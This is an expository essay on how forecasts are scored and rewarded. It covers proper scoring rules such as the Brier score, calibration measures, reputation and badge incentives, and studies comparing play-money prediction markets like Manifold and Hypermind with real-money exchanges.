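# Reputation as the only reward for honest forecasting, by people and by AI agents

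## How forecasts are scored and what a reputation reward is

A forecasting platform is a website where people estimate how likely future events are and the operator later checks those estimates against what happened. For example, a user might give a 15% chance that North Korea will test a missile before a certain date. Good Judgment Open, one of the larger platforms, has more than 100,000 users, according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*. They forecast without pay, but they can gain a score, a place in a ranking, a title, or the trust of people who read their forecasts. Other platforms hand out play money, which users cannot turn back into cash. A reputation reward is anything a forecaster gains from a forecasting record other than direct payment.

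Some ways of scoring a forecast give people the best expected score when they state exactly what they believe. Whether that makes unpaid forecasters honest and careful also depends on how much they value the score, which is harder to determine.

### Calibration is not skill

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0% and 100%. A single forecast is nearly impossible to refute, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, but many forecasts can be tested together. A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

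Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau with how often it rained. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had given rain less than a 20% chance, and only half the time when they had given it 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when they gave it a higher chance, but most of their probabilities were too high.

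However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning without looking out of the window is calibrated. A forecaster who cares only about the calibration grade can even do better this way than by being informative. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances of many events are scattered between one third and two thirds. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts that give the same number, compares that number with how often the events in the group happened, and averages the gaps. A forecaster who says 50% every time has one big group, and its gap shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. A forecaster who knows every true chance and states it will almost never use the same number twice. Each group then holds a single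 event, which either happened or did not, so the measured error is at least one third. Other calibration measures then in use had the same flaw, since replacing every forecast with the average of them all never led to a worse grade.

Hartline and colleagues also built a calibration measure that does not penalize honesty. For each possible cut-off, it splits the forecasts into those below and those above, adds up the misses on each side so that overshoots and undershoots cancel, and squares the two totals. It then averages the results over all cut-offs. The expected score has one part that falls to zero when the forecasts equal the true chances, and another that is due to luck and that no forecast can change. But on a given set of events, stating the average true chance every time scores exactly as well as stating each true chance, so the measure gives no credit for telling one event from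 another.

### The Brier score and why honesty minimises it

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Brier added the squared gaps for the event and its opposite, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. Good Judgment Open still does this, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so a 70% forecast scores 0.18 there if the event happens. Halving such a score converts it to the scale from 0 to 1.

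In Brier's example, a forecaster gave the chance of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The forecaster scored 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, more than twice as bad despite perfect calibration. Forecasting the long-run climate average of 20% every time would have scored 0.22. Recognising that the period was wetter than usual would therefore have improved the score by only 0.01, while judging which occasions were likely to be wet improved it by a further 0.115.

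Brier worried mostly about gaming. A forecaster can find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the grade than to work out the weather, and may end up "playing the system". A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Plausible rules can fail this test. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, considers a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened. If you forecast whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% earns 0.80.

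The Brier score passes, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Let $p$ be the probability a forecaster believes and $q$ the one they state. By their own lights the event happens with probability $p$, at a cost of $(1-q)^2$, and fails to happen with probability $1-p$, at a cost of $q^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not contain $q$, so the stated forecast does not affect it. The other term is a square, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Lying therefore worsens the expected score by $(q-p)^2$, the same penalty that *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives for the Brier score.

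A forecaster who believes 70% but states 90% is exaggerating, which means stating a probability nearer to 0% or 100% than one believes. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from an honest report. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between belief and report. But the exaggerator gets the better score on that question seven times in ten (0.01 against 0.09) and a much worse one the other three times. Because exaggerating is worse only on average, properness can fail when only the top place counts, since a forecaster may then do better by gambling on a good run.

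The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident wrong forecasts far more heavily. According to Metaculus, a forecaster who raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the two rules to Brier's paper and to one by Good in 1952.

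### What a reward has to do

A proper score motivates people only if they want what it measures. A working reward must get forecasters to report what they believe and put in the effort that makes a belief worth reporting, and it must show everyone else which forecasters are good.

The proof above covers the first task, but it assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average score. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how this assumption can fail even when money is at stake. Suppose an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid 100 minus 100 times the Brier score. The honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, which averages 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 for certain, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%. Forecasters who work for reputation may well have the same problem, if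 one embarrassing miss hurts them more than several good calls help.

Whether the honest report is the best one also depends on how the reward is calculated from the score. If a platform doubles every score, or adds ten points to each, the honest report stays the best one, because the average score for every possible report changes in the same way. With a badge for finishing in the top 1%, it may not, because the forecaster gets the whole reward for crossing a threshold and nothing for a score below it.

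*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) notes that any proper rule draws out a belief the forecaster has already formed, but not every proper rule makes it worthwhile to seek information that takes effort to gather. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and an hour of reading would move the estimate to either 60% or 40%. Under the Brier score, the reading improves the expected result from 0.25 to 0.24, a gain of 0.01. A cruder rule gives 1 point if the side the forecaster called more likely comes up and 0 if it does not. Under that rule, the forecaster expects 0.5 without the reading and 0.6 with it, a gain of 0.1, which is ten times as much. Honesty is still a best response under the crude rule, and Liu and Saona prove that, in their model of risk aversion, rules of this type keep that property however risk-averse the forecaster is.

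The drawback is that the crude rule treats 60% and 95% alike. Liu and Saona find that, for yes-or-no questions with limited payments, there is always a rule of this kind that gives the strongest possible incentive for research. Such a rule has one set of payments for every report below the starting probability and another for every report above it. A designer who wants fine-grained probabilities has to give up some of that incentive.

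The third task, finding out who is good, takes many questions. Suppose events have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 60%. The first scores better by 0.01 per question on average, but luck moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09 in either direction. The average lead reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 340 unrelated questions. If the second forecaster is off by twenty points instead of ten, it takes about 85.

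*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that forecasters with accurate records tend to stay accurate. This makes a track record, the stored history of someone's forecasts and scores, worth waiting for and consulting. Researchers also study how best to read a track record, and *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) compares the available measures of skill on a single dataset.

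These tasks can conflict, and platforms do not weigh them equally. When Metaculus replaced its old points, it said the new scores should be simple, consistent and proper, and should identify and reward true skill. It did not name effort among these aims, though other parts of the site's rules encourage it.

### The kinds of reward

Economists usually picture a forecaster paid in proportion to a proper score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that this is rare outside laboratories. Most real settings rank people and reward those at the top. The Netflix Prize, for instance, offered $1,000,000 to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate films.

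Metaculus tournaments come closer to textbook proper scoring. A forecaster's Peer score is the average difference between their logarithmic score and everybody else's, and Metaculus adds these scores up over the tournament. Each forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that sum, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when the tournament has enough independent questions. This claim is weaker than what has been proved for the Brier score, because squaring a total, unlike multiplying it by a constant, can give forecasters a reason to report something other than their true beliefs.

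Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Users buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. They trade in a currency called mana and start with 1,000 units for free. Manifold says they compete for social prestige and a sense of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) describes play money as a reputation system in disguise, because a large balance suggests a good forecaster. Users can also buy mana with real money, which makes a balance a less reliable sign of skill, so the essay credits Manifold for basing reputation on trading profits instead.

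The same essay is sceptical that points bring any reputation at all. Its author is a well-known blogger with a Metaculus account, and nobody deciding how much to trust the blog had ever asked for a Metaculus score. That was a fair complaint in 2022, and for most users it probably still is, but the top forecasters can now get paid work from their records. *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, describes a 2025 programme that paid the site's most accurate and engaged forecasters, and a few from similar sites, for 8 to 10 hours of work a month. In July 2026 Metaculus said that its own Pro Forecasters each had at least 176 resolved questions, with a median above 900, and had all ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform. A record of 176 questions is long enough to reveal twenty-point errors but too short to distinguish two forecasters who differ by ten points, so the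 median is more reassuring than the minimum.

Forecasters can also earn medals and titles. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes gold, silver and bronze medals, with gold going to roughly the top 1% of each leaderboard. The Good Judgment Project, the research tournament from which Good Judgment Open grew, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference.

| Reward | Example | Is cash involved? |
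|---|---|---|
| Cash by score | Metaculus tournament prizes, shared out by squared Peer score totals | Yes |
| Cash by rank | Netflix Prize, for the best team | Yes |
| Play money | Mana on Manifold | Users can buy mana but cannot cash it in |
| Points and leaderboards | Accuracy rankings in Good Judgment Open challenges | No |
| Titles | Metaculus medals | Not for the medal, though the same tournament may have a prize pool |
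| Being hired or selected | RAND Forecasting Initiative Pro Forecasters | Yes, as pay for later forecasts |

The last column is a simplification, because platforms known for running on points or play money often offer some cash too. Manifold ran a cash sweepstakes until February 2025 and then went back to mana alone, according to Ahmed in *Manifold Predictions Review*. Metaculus offered $58,000 to the makers of forecasting bots in its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. The reward can also change while a question is open. Under the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), the forecasts standing on January 17 determined how a $10,000 pool was divided. Entrants could keep updating their forecasts after that date, but only for their place on the leaderboards.

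## Play-money markets and their accuracy against real-money markets

A play-money balance signals its owner's skill. It also limits how far the owner can move the market's forecast, which points and medals usually don't do. Economists have long suspected that traders forecast less carefully when they have no cash at risk, and since 2004 researchers have tested this by comparing play-money markets with real-money ones. Several of these comparisons found little or no difference, but they have weaknesses that could hide a real difference.

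### How a balance becomes a weight

New traders spend their starting balance on shares, which on a typical question pay 100 units if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who believes the event has a 55% chance expects a share to pay 55 on average, so they expect to profit by buying at 40. Buying pushes the price up, and traders who think it is too high sell, until the two sides balance. If the price settles at 47, the market's forecast is 47%. On NewsFutures, one of the early play-money exchanges, traders dealt directly with one another, while on Manifold a program takes the other side of the trade, using mana (Manifold's play money) supplied by the question's creator.

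When the question resolves, the winners have more to spend on the next one. A standard model shows what this does to the forecast. Suppose trader $i$ has a balance $w_i$ and gives the event a probability $p_i$, while the price, written as a probability, is $m$. Suppose also that each trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their balance, a cautious strategy that gamblers call Kelly betting. Such a trader picks a position that turns the balance into $w_i p_i/m$ if the event happens and $w_i(1-p_i)/(1-m)$ if it does not. If each share pays 1, the number of shares this takes is the difference between the two:

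$$w_i\frac{p_i}{m} - w_i\frac{1-p_i}{1-m} = \frac{w_i(p_i-m)}{m(1-m)}.$$

The number is positive for buyers and negative for sellers. When traders deal only with one another, the purchases and sales must cancel, so these numbers add up to zero. Solving for the price gives

$$m = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

which is the average belief, weighted by balance. Take two traders with 1,000 units each, one of whom believes 80% and the other 40%. The price is 60%. If the event happens, their balances become 1,333 and 667. If they hold the same two beliefs about the next question, the price will be 67%, because the trader who did better now counts for twice as much.

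In theory, when a question resolves, a trader's balance is multiplied by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. The logarithm of the balance therefore changes by the trader's logarithmic score minus the market's, so the balance is a track record under a proper scoring rule. Real traders do not follow the formula closely, but richer ones can still move prices further.

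In both play-money and cash markets, traders with more money can influence the price more. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, pointed out that a person's cash may come from an inheritance or a talent for something other than forecasting. They argued that on a play-money exchange the only way to become rich is to have forecast well, so the traders with the most influence should be better forecasters. But they also expected cash to give people a stronger reason to do research, and they left open which effect was larger.

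### Top-ups, inflation and loans

The argument that play money weights traders' opinions better depends on balances coming only from forecasting, which is true on few sites. NewsFutures gave a small amount of play money to each new trader and again to anyone whose net worth fell below a certain level. After more than two years, some skilled traders held up to 20,000 times the initial allowance.

Inflation need not harm the forecast, since doubling every balance would leave each trader's share of the total unchanged. Top-ups are worse because they go to people who have just lost, which restores some of the influence those traders lost through their forecasts. They also keep a site active, which is presumably why operators offer them.

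Manifold users can earn mana regardless of how accurate their predictions are. They get a daily bonus for making at least one prediction, which rises to 25 mana a day, and 1,000 mana for referring a new user. A year-long daily streak earns about 9,000 mana, nine times the starting balance. A user complained in *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation* (2025) that nothing took mana out of circulation.

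Borrowing also weakens the link between a trader's skill and their influence on prices. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) lets users borrow up to 100% of their net worth at 0.03% interest a day, though loans on any one market cannot exceed 5% of net worth. A trader who borrows the maximum has up to twice the spending power of an equally successful trader who does not borrow. According to *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025), users had already built structured loans in mana and restaged the 2008 financial crash.

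### The football experiment

The 2004 study began as a bet, according to Servan-Schreiber (2026) in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*. He challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to wager a bottle of wine on whether real-money markets predicted better than NewsFutures, the play-money market he ran. They recruited two more authors and compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, an Irish-based exchange where Americans bet their own money.

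NewsFutures and TradeSports both sold contracts that paid 100 if a given American football team won. For 208 games between September and December 2003, the researchers recorded the last price before noon on game day, without the traders' knowledge. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, while a TradeSports contract attracted an average of $7,530 in trades. The researchers entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, an online contest in which 1,947 people stated each team's chance of winning. Its proper scoring rule awarded 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability given to the losing team.

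| Measure | Average of contest entrants' forecasts | TradeSports (cash) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Contest points per game (higher is better) | 9.32 | 12.41 | 12.43 |
| Logarithmic score (nearer zero is better) | −0.649 | −0.631 | −0.631 |

The mean absolute error here is the average probability a market gave to the losing team. None of the differences between NewsFutures and TradeSports was close to statistically significant. NewsFutures ranked 11th in the contest and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks, and they finished the season 6th and 8th.

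Two further tests used cases where the exchanges' prices differed. In the first, an imaginary trader bought at the TradeSports price whenever the NewsFutures price was higher and sold when it was lower, for a return of 4.8%. In the second, the trader traded at NewsFutures prices, using TradeSports prices as the guide, and made 8.0%, which hints that the real-money market was slightly more accurate. These returns are hypothetical, because nobody knows whether those trades could have been made. Since both strategies made money, the best estimate probably lay between the two prices.

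The second test was a regression that predicted wins from the two markets' prices. The estimated weights were 0.50 for TradeSports and 0.51 for NewsFutures, which the researchers interpreted as equal accuracy. But the standard errors were 0.75 and 0.72, so the data were also consistent with giving all the weight to either market. The two sets of prices had a correlation of 0.97, which made their weights hard to estimate separately.

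By a rough calculation, 208 games were too few to show which market was more accurate. The prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. If TradeSports had priced every game at its true probability, the expected Brier penalty for NewsFutures would have been the average squared gap between the prices, or about 0.002. Chance shifts the difference in scores on a single game by about 0.04, so it would take around 1,800 games for the cash market's lead to reach twice its standard error. Still, someone who relied on the play-money prices that season would have lost no noticeable accuracy.

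The play money also had some real value, because at the end of each month the richest NewsFutures traders could bid it in auctions for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Football is a favourable case for play money, as the researchers acknowledged, because fans and the press examine every team for their own reasons. A play-money exchange would have a harder time with subjects that people research only when they are paid.

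### Markets outside football

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared play-money and real-money markets on a wider range of events. According to *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008), the two did equally well on baseball, basketball and hockey. Real-money markets were significantly more accurate at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and were also better on a small set of other events, including politics, golf and tennis.

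One explanation Rosenbloom and Notz offered is that anyone can look up bookmakers' odds on team sports, so play-money traders have a good forecast to start from. Where such odds are harder to find, people with useful knowledge go to real-money markets, where they can profit from it. Their other explanation was that losers in a real-money market run out of money and leave, while play-money sites keep them. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had argued nearly the reverse, that play-money markets do more to reduce the influence of bad forecasters. Which argument holds for a particular site depends on whether traders can top up their balances.

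Gruca and colleagues tested both ideas on films. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game, gives each new player H$2 million. Its shares track box-office takings instead of a yes-or-no event, so a price of H$75 corresponds to a forecast of $75 million over a film's first four weekends. The Iowa Electronic Market, run by the University of Iowa, sold cash contracts on ranges of takings for 19 of the same films between 1998 and 2007.

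The researchers fitted a bell curve to the Iowa prices to get a single forecast for each film. They measured each error as a share of the average of the forecast and the result. The mean error was 0.31 for the play-money game and 0.41 for the Iowa cash market, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The two markets' errors had a correlation of 0.93, so they mostly went wrong on the same films and in the same direction.

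The cash market was a weak benchmark, however. Only people with an academic affiliation could trade in it. In nine of the markets, every trader was a business student who had to make at least two trades for a course, using a $5 or $10 account from the organisers. For the 2003 film *Tears of the Sun*, the Iowa prices implied an 87% chance of takings above $60 million. The film earned $41 million, and the contract for that outcome had been trading at about three cents on the dollar.

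Gruca and colleagues also checked whether play-money forecasts improve as good traders grow richer. They compared the Hollywood exchange's forecasts of opening weekends with the results for 568 films released between 1999 and 2002. The mean error was 0.374 in 1999, 0.295 in 2000, 0.331 in 2001 and 0.363 in 2002, with no significant change. They suggested that newcomers had diluted the influence of experienced traders, since the site grew from 350,000 registered traders in 1999 to more than a million by 2003. This is evidence against expecting a growing site's forecasts to improve every year because richer traders have more influence. That influence may still have helped, because the forecasts might have got worse without it.

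Both studies compared two sites with different users, so differences between the users could hide or mimic the effect of money. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) avoided this problem by studying iPredict, a site that offered both kinds of contract. Across 44,169 trading observations, play-money contracts were slightly but not significantly more accurate. Among contracts on the same events, the real-money ones were significantly more accurate. This second comparison deserves the most weight among the older studies because it holds both the site and the question fixed. The change in result also shows how much a comparison can depend on which questions each currency covers.

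### Hypermind against Polymarket and Kalshi

The fullest recent case for play money is *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), whose author now runs Hypermind, a play-money market that opened in 2014. The paper covers 1,141 resolved markets with 981,180 trades, about 70% of them on elections and geopolitics. Hypermind's traders all start with the same balance and get no refills, so the site comes closer than most to the conditions that wealth-weighting theory requires.

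Hypermind does pay some cash, though. Its best traders share yearly prizes in proportion to their play-money profits. These prizes came to €72,000 over the whole period, or about €63 per market, which is tiny beside the sums on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money exchanges. Still, Hypermind combines small prizes with reputation, so its results cannot show the effect of reputation alone.

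Hypermind, Polymarket and Kalshi have listed very few identical questions, so Servan-Schreiber used figures from Brier.fyi, an independent site, for 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets that had close counterparts on other platforms. Halfway through each market's life, the average Brier score was 0.119 for Hypermind, 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. The gap was partly because both cash exchanges scored badly on sport, and Hypermind lists little of it. When Servan-Schreiber reweighted their scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics, Polymarket's fell to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151.

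Topic labels correct only roughly for difficulty, because "elections" covers both safe seats and dead heats. The scoring method may also favor some platforms. Hypermind's figure scores each candidate in a multi-way race as a separate yes-or-no forecast. If a market gives each of ten equally matched candidates 10%, the average Brier score is 0.09, whereas a 50% forecast on an even two-way race scores 0.25. A platform with more long lists of candidates therefore looks more accurate without forecasting any better. The effect on Hypermind is probably modest, since its two-way markets averaged 0.125 over their lifetimes on the same scale. Servan-Schreiber concluded only that the three platforms' accuracy is very likely in the same range, and said a decisive test would need identically worded questions with prices from the same moments.

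The report also finds all three well calibrated. The average gap between a market's price and how often such events happened was 1.8 points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. But 88% of the Kalshi markets in that comparison were priced between 45% and 50%, most of them short-term contracts on near coin flips, so these gaps are little evidence of which crowd knows more.

Servan-Schreiber makes one direct comparison, on four votes in 2016 and 2017: the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind's daily forecasts were on average 16% better than those of PredictIt, an American cash market with strict limits on stakes, and 17% better than those of the British exchange Betfair. Four votes is a very small sample, and Servan-Schreiber chose them because they had been hard to predict. When a favourite loses, the market that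 gave it the lowest probability scores best, even if its traders had no better information and its prices were simply less extreme.

### Manifold on matched questions

Manifold is a cleaner test of reputation, at least since it stopped paying cash prizes. Its *Calibration* page reports a Brier score of 0.174 for a sample of past trades on questions with 15 or more traders. The page also claims that Manifold beat real-money markets on the 2022 US midterm elections and was almost as accurate as the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Races in a national election tend to swing together, so the midterms provide far fewer independent tests than the number of seats.

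*Calibration City*, by wasabipesto, the maker of Brier.fyi, matched markets on the same questions across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and had linked 931 of them when the site went live. No platform was best on every topic. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, and Metaculus was best on science. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, commented that he was "slightly peeved" by its low ranking.

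A Metaculus employee made a smaller comparison, of 64 questions that a bot copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The Metaculus community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.107 for Manifold's price, and was more accurate on 48 of the questions. The employee disclosed the conflict of interest and noted that Metaculus had far more forecasters on these questions. Neither site requires users to bet cash, so this compares two reputation systems. Manifold's low rank among the 931 linked markets may therefore be due as much to its design, or to the attention its questions get, as to the absence of money.

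Matching questions by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. A student writing a thesis on Polymarket and Manifold planned to use at least 150 pairs. After collecting about 100, the student found that one pair matched an interest-rate decision in November 2024 with one in November 2023. Manifund's *comparing forecasting platform accuracy* had found only 43 comparable questions when it reported its progress, and was still fixing data errors.

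### Manifold's bias towards yes, and its trial of cash prizes

Manifold's prices seem to be too high, especially on new questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compared prices with outcomes and found that they overstated the chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points three days after a market opened. The gap was about 6 points halfway through and 1 point just before the end. Much of this overstatement may come from 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved yes. Early prices on these markets were less accurate than a constant forecast of 16% would have been. Users may buy yes on a friend's resolution to encourage them, since doing so costs no real money.

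The author withdrew the post after a reader objected to its filters. The analysis had dropped markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and nobody could have known which markets those would be when the early forecasts were made. The first filter could create some of the bias. A market on whether something will happen by June usually ends early only if the thing happens, so dropping short-lived markets removes more that resolved yes than no. The direction of the bias is plausible, but the figure of 8 points is unreliable.

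Manifold is also an example of a play-money site that added cash. Mana had always had some real value, because users could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. In April 2024 the company announced a new rate of 1,000 to the dollar, and Thunberg (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged people to give before it took effect. Manifold's *Why pivot* explained that the company was not working as a business. The company had sold about $130,000 of mana and was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly funded by a grant.

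The new plan relied on American sweepstakes law. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) says that users would buy points, receive sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, bet the tokens and exchange their winnings for money. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* says that selected questions got a second market in these tokens, on the same page and with the same wording as the mana market. This was close to the paired design that most studies lack, except that users could see the price in one market before trading in the other. The stakes could also be very small. On one question about Ukraine and Crimea, the most successful cash trader had made a profit of 3.57 in the cash currency when Manifold closed the market.

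After shutting down its cash version, Manifold told investors in a letter that the version had fallen short of expectations and made the site confusing. Looser federal rules had also strengthened Kalshi's position. Site use and the conversion of new users began rising again after the return to mana, and the company now hoped to earn money from a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments. The episode suggests that Manifold's users did not come for cash, but higher usage does not show that forecasts improved.

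### Thin trading and copied prices

Evidence from the 2024 US election campaign counts against the idea that accuracy rises steadily with the sums at stake. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports results by Clinton and Huang on more than 2,500 markets from the campaign. PredictIt, which had long capped positions at $850, beat chance in 93% of its markets, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, the biggest of the three. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". The figures are weak evidence that caps help, because they cover every political market on each exchange, and the mix of easy and hard questions differs between exchanges.

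Very thin trading does seem to reduce accuracy in both real-money and play-money markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that real-money markets beat poll-based models of the presidential race, but that Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days with little trading, were less accurate. On Manifold, the withdrawn post found that thinly traded prices were only slightly better than a forecast of the average outcome. Accuracy improved mostly over the first 1,000 mana of trading and stopped improving beyond about 10,000. The student's price charts contain flat lines where Manifold users had forgotten a market and left its price wrong while Polymarket's price moved. Play money will therefore look less accurate in a test that includes many forgotten markets than in one that keeps only busy questions.

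Thin trading and subject matter also interact. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts sport at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, while Hypermind has hardly any sport. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) sorted markets by topic and placed 42.5% of Polymarket's under "other", a long tail that includes celebrity events and memes. An exchange's overall accuracy therefore reflects what people there like to bet on more than it reflects the effect of cash.

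It is hard to rule out that play-money markets get some of their accuracy by copying real-money prices. A play-money trader who looks up the price on a cash exchange and trades towards it profits whenever that price is better, and the play-money market then looks as accurate as the cash one without having produced the information. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argued that this had not happened in 2003, because NewsFutures and TradeSports prices differed by more than pure copying of bookmakers' odds would allow. The average gap of 3.4 points rules out exact copying, but not traders who start from the odds and adjust them a little.

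Real-money traders can also copy play-money prices. Hollywood Stock Exchange shares often start trading while a film is little more than an idea, whereas the Iowa markets opened only 4 to 19 days before release. The Iowa students could look up a forecast from a game with hundreds of thousands of players before placing their two compulsory trades. If many did, the Iowa prices were largely noisy copies of the play-money forecast, and the tie between the markets doesn't compare two independent forecasts.

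Copying in either direction brings the two prices closer together and makes a real difference in accuracy harder to find. This strengthens the iPredict result, since real-money contracts were more accurate on the same events even though traders could have copied prices between the two. Price records with exact times would show which market moved first, and so which traders were doing the research.

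## What makes unpaid forecasters put in effort

Somebody has to do the research behind a market's price, and on a site without cash rewards, that person works for a score, a rank or a title. A proper score alone rewards the research very little. If an evening of reading moves a forecast from 60% to a better-informed 70%, the expected Brier score improves by the square of the gap, or 0.01. Over a record of 100 questions, that improves the forecaster's average by 0.0001.

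The squaring also means that the last improvements to a forecast improve its expected score the least. If the best available estimate is 80%, moving from 60% to 70% improves the expected score by 0.03, but moving from 70% to 80% improves it by only 0.01. A rough guess therefore earns most of the reward. A sponsor who pays cash can raise the payments until the last ten percentage points are worth an evening's reading. A site that awards only points can't do this, because multiplying everyone's points by 1,000 doesn't change how they rank.

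### Scoring rules built for effort

Some theorists have looked for proper scoring rules that motivate more effort. One is the crude rule described earlier, which gives a fixed reward for picking the right side. Liu and Saona find that a more risk-averse person may be willing to work harder under this rule, so fear of embarrassing misses does not always reduce forecasters' effort.

Research on a real question can take weeks. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) is about a forecaster who looks for decisive evidence and may not find any. Rewarding a correct guess is the best way to keep the forecaster searching, but the designer has to balance the rewards for the two outcomes. A bigger reward for correctly predicting one of them makes the forecaster search longer but weakens the incentive to start.

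*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that the usual practice of averaging scores across many questions is far from optimal for motivating effort. A better rule scores forecasters only on the question where their own report gives the highest expected score. However, readers would learn little about who forecasts well from a record of one favourable question per forecaster.

A site rarely knows what its users could find out or how hard it would be for them, which is an argument for using the Brier score. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* compares the site's problem to that of a teacher who wants every student to grade assignments carefully, though some learn more than others from reading them. Across a large family of such cases, a quadratic rule such as the Brier score gives the strongest guaranteed incentive.

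### How a cut-off magnifies small gains

With ranks and badges, a small gain can decide whether someone gets the whole reward. Suppose a site gives a badge to everyone whose average Brier score over 100 questions beats a fixed cut-off. Researching every question improves a forecaster's expected average by 0.01, and luck moves it by about 0.009 in either direction, in line with the earlier estimate of 0.09 for a single question. If luck follows a bell curve, the chances of winning the badge are as follows.

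| Expected average before research | Chance without research | Chance with research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 worse than the cut-off | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01 worse than the cut-off | 13% | 50% |
| Level with the cut-off | 50% | 87% |
| 0.03 better than the cut-off | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same work raises the chance of earning a badge by 37 percentage points for forecasters at the cutoff, but by only about one point for those well below it. The best forecasters gain nothing from it unless there is a higher badge to aim for. A gold medal for the top 1% therefore motivates people who are already close to winning it, and some of them may find it easier to exaggerate their forecasts than to read about the questions.

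### Badges as status

*Social Status and Badge Design* (Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, 2013) assumes that a website's badges are worth only the status they signal. A user's status falls as the fraction of other users with an equal or better badge rises. Someone with twice the ability needs half the effort to make the same contribution. Each user weighs status against effort, and the site's owner wants the largest total contribution.

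The best design is a leaderboard with a cut-off. Users who contribute less than the cut-off all get the same lowest badge, and each user above it gets their own rank. Grouping the weakest users together makes the next step up in status larger, which gives more able users a stronger reason to take it.

How well simpler designs work depends on what users want. If users mainly want to avoid being at the bottom and care less about each further step up, a single badge for passing a fixed threshold draws at least a quarter of the best possible total effort, while a leaderboard without a cut-off can do arbitrarily badly. If users value each step up more than the last, the leaderboard draws at least half of the best possible total, and a single badge can do arbitrarily badly because it gives ambitious users no higher rank to work for.

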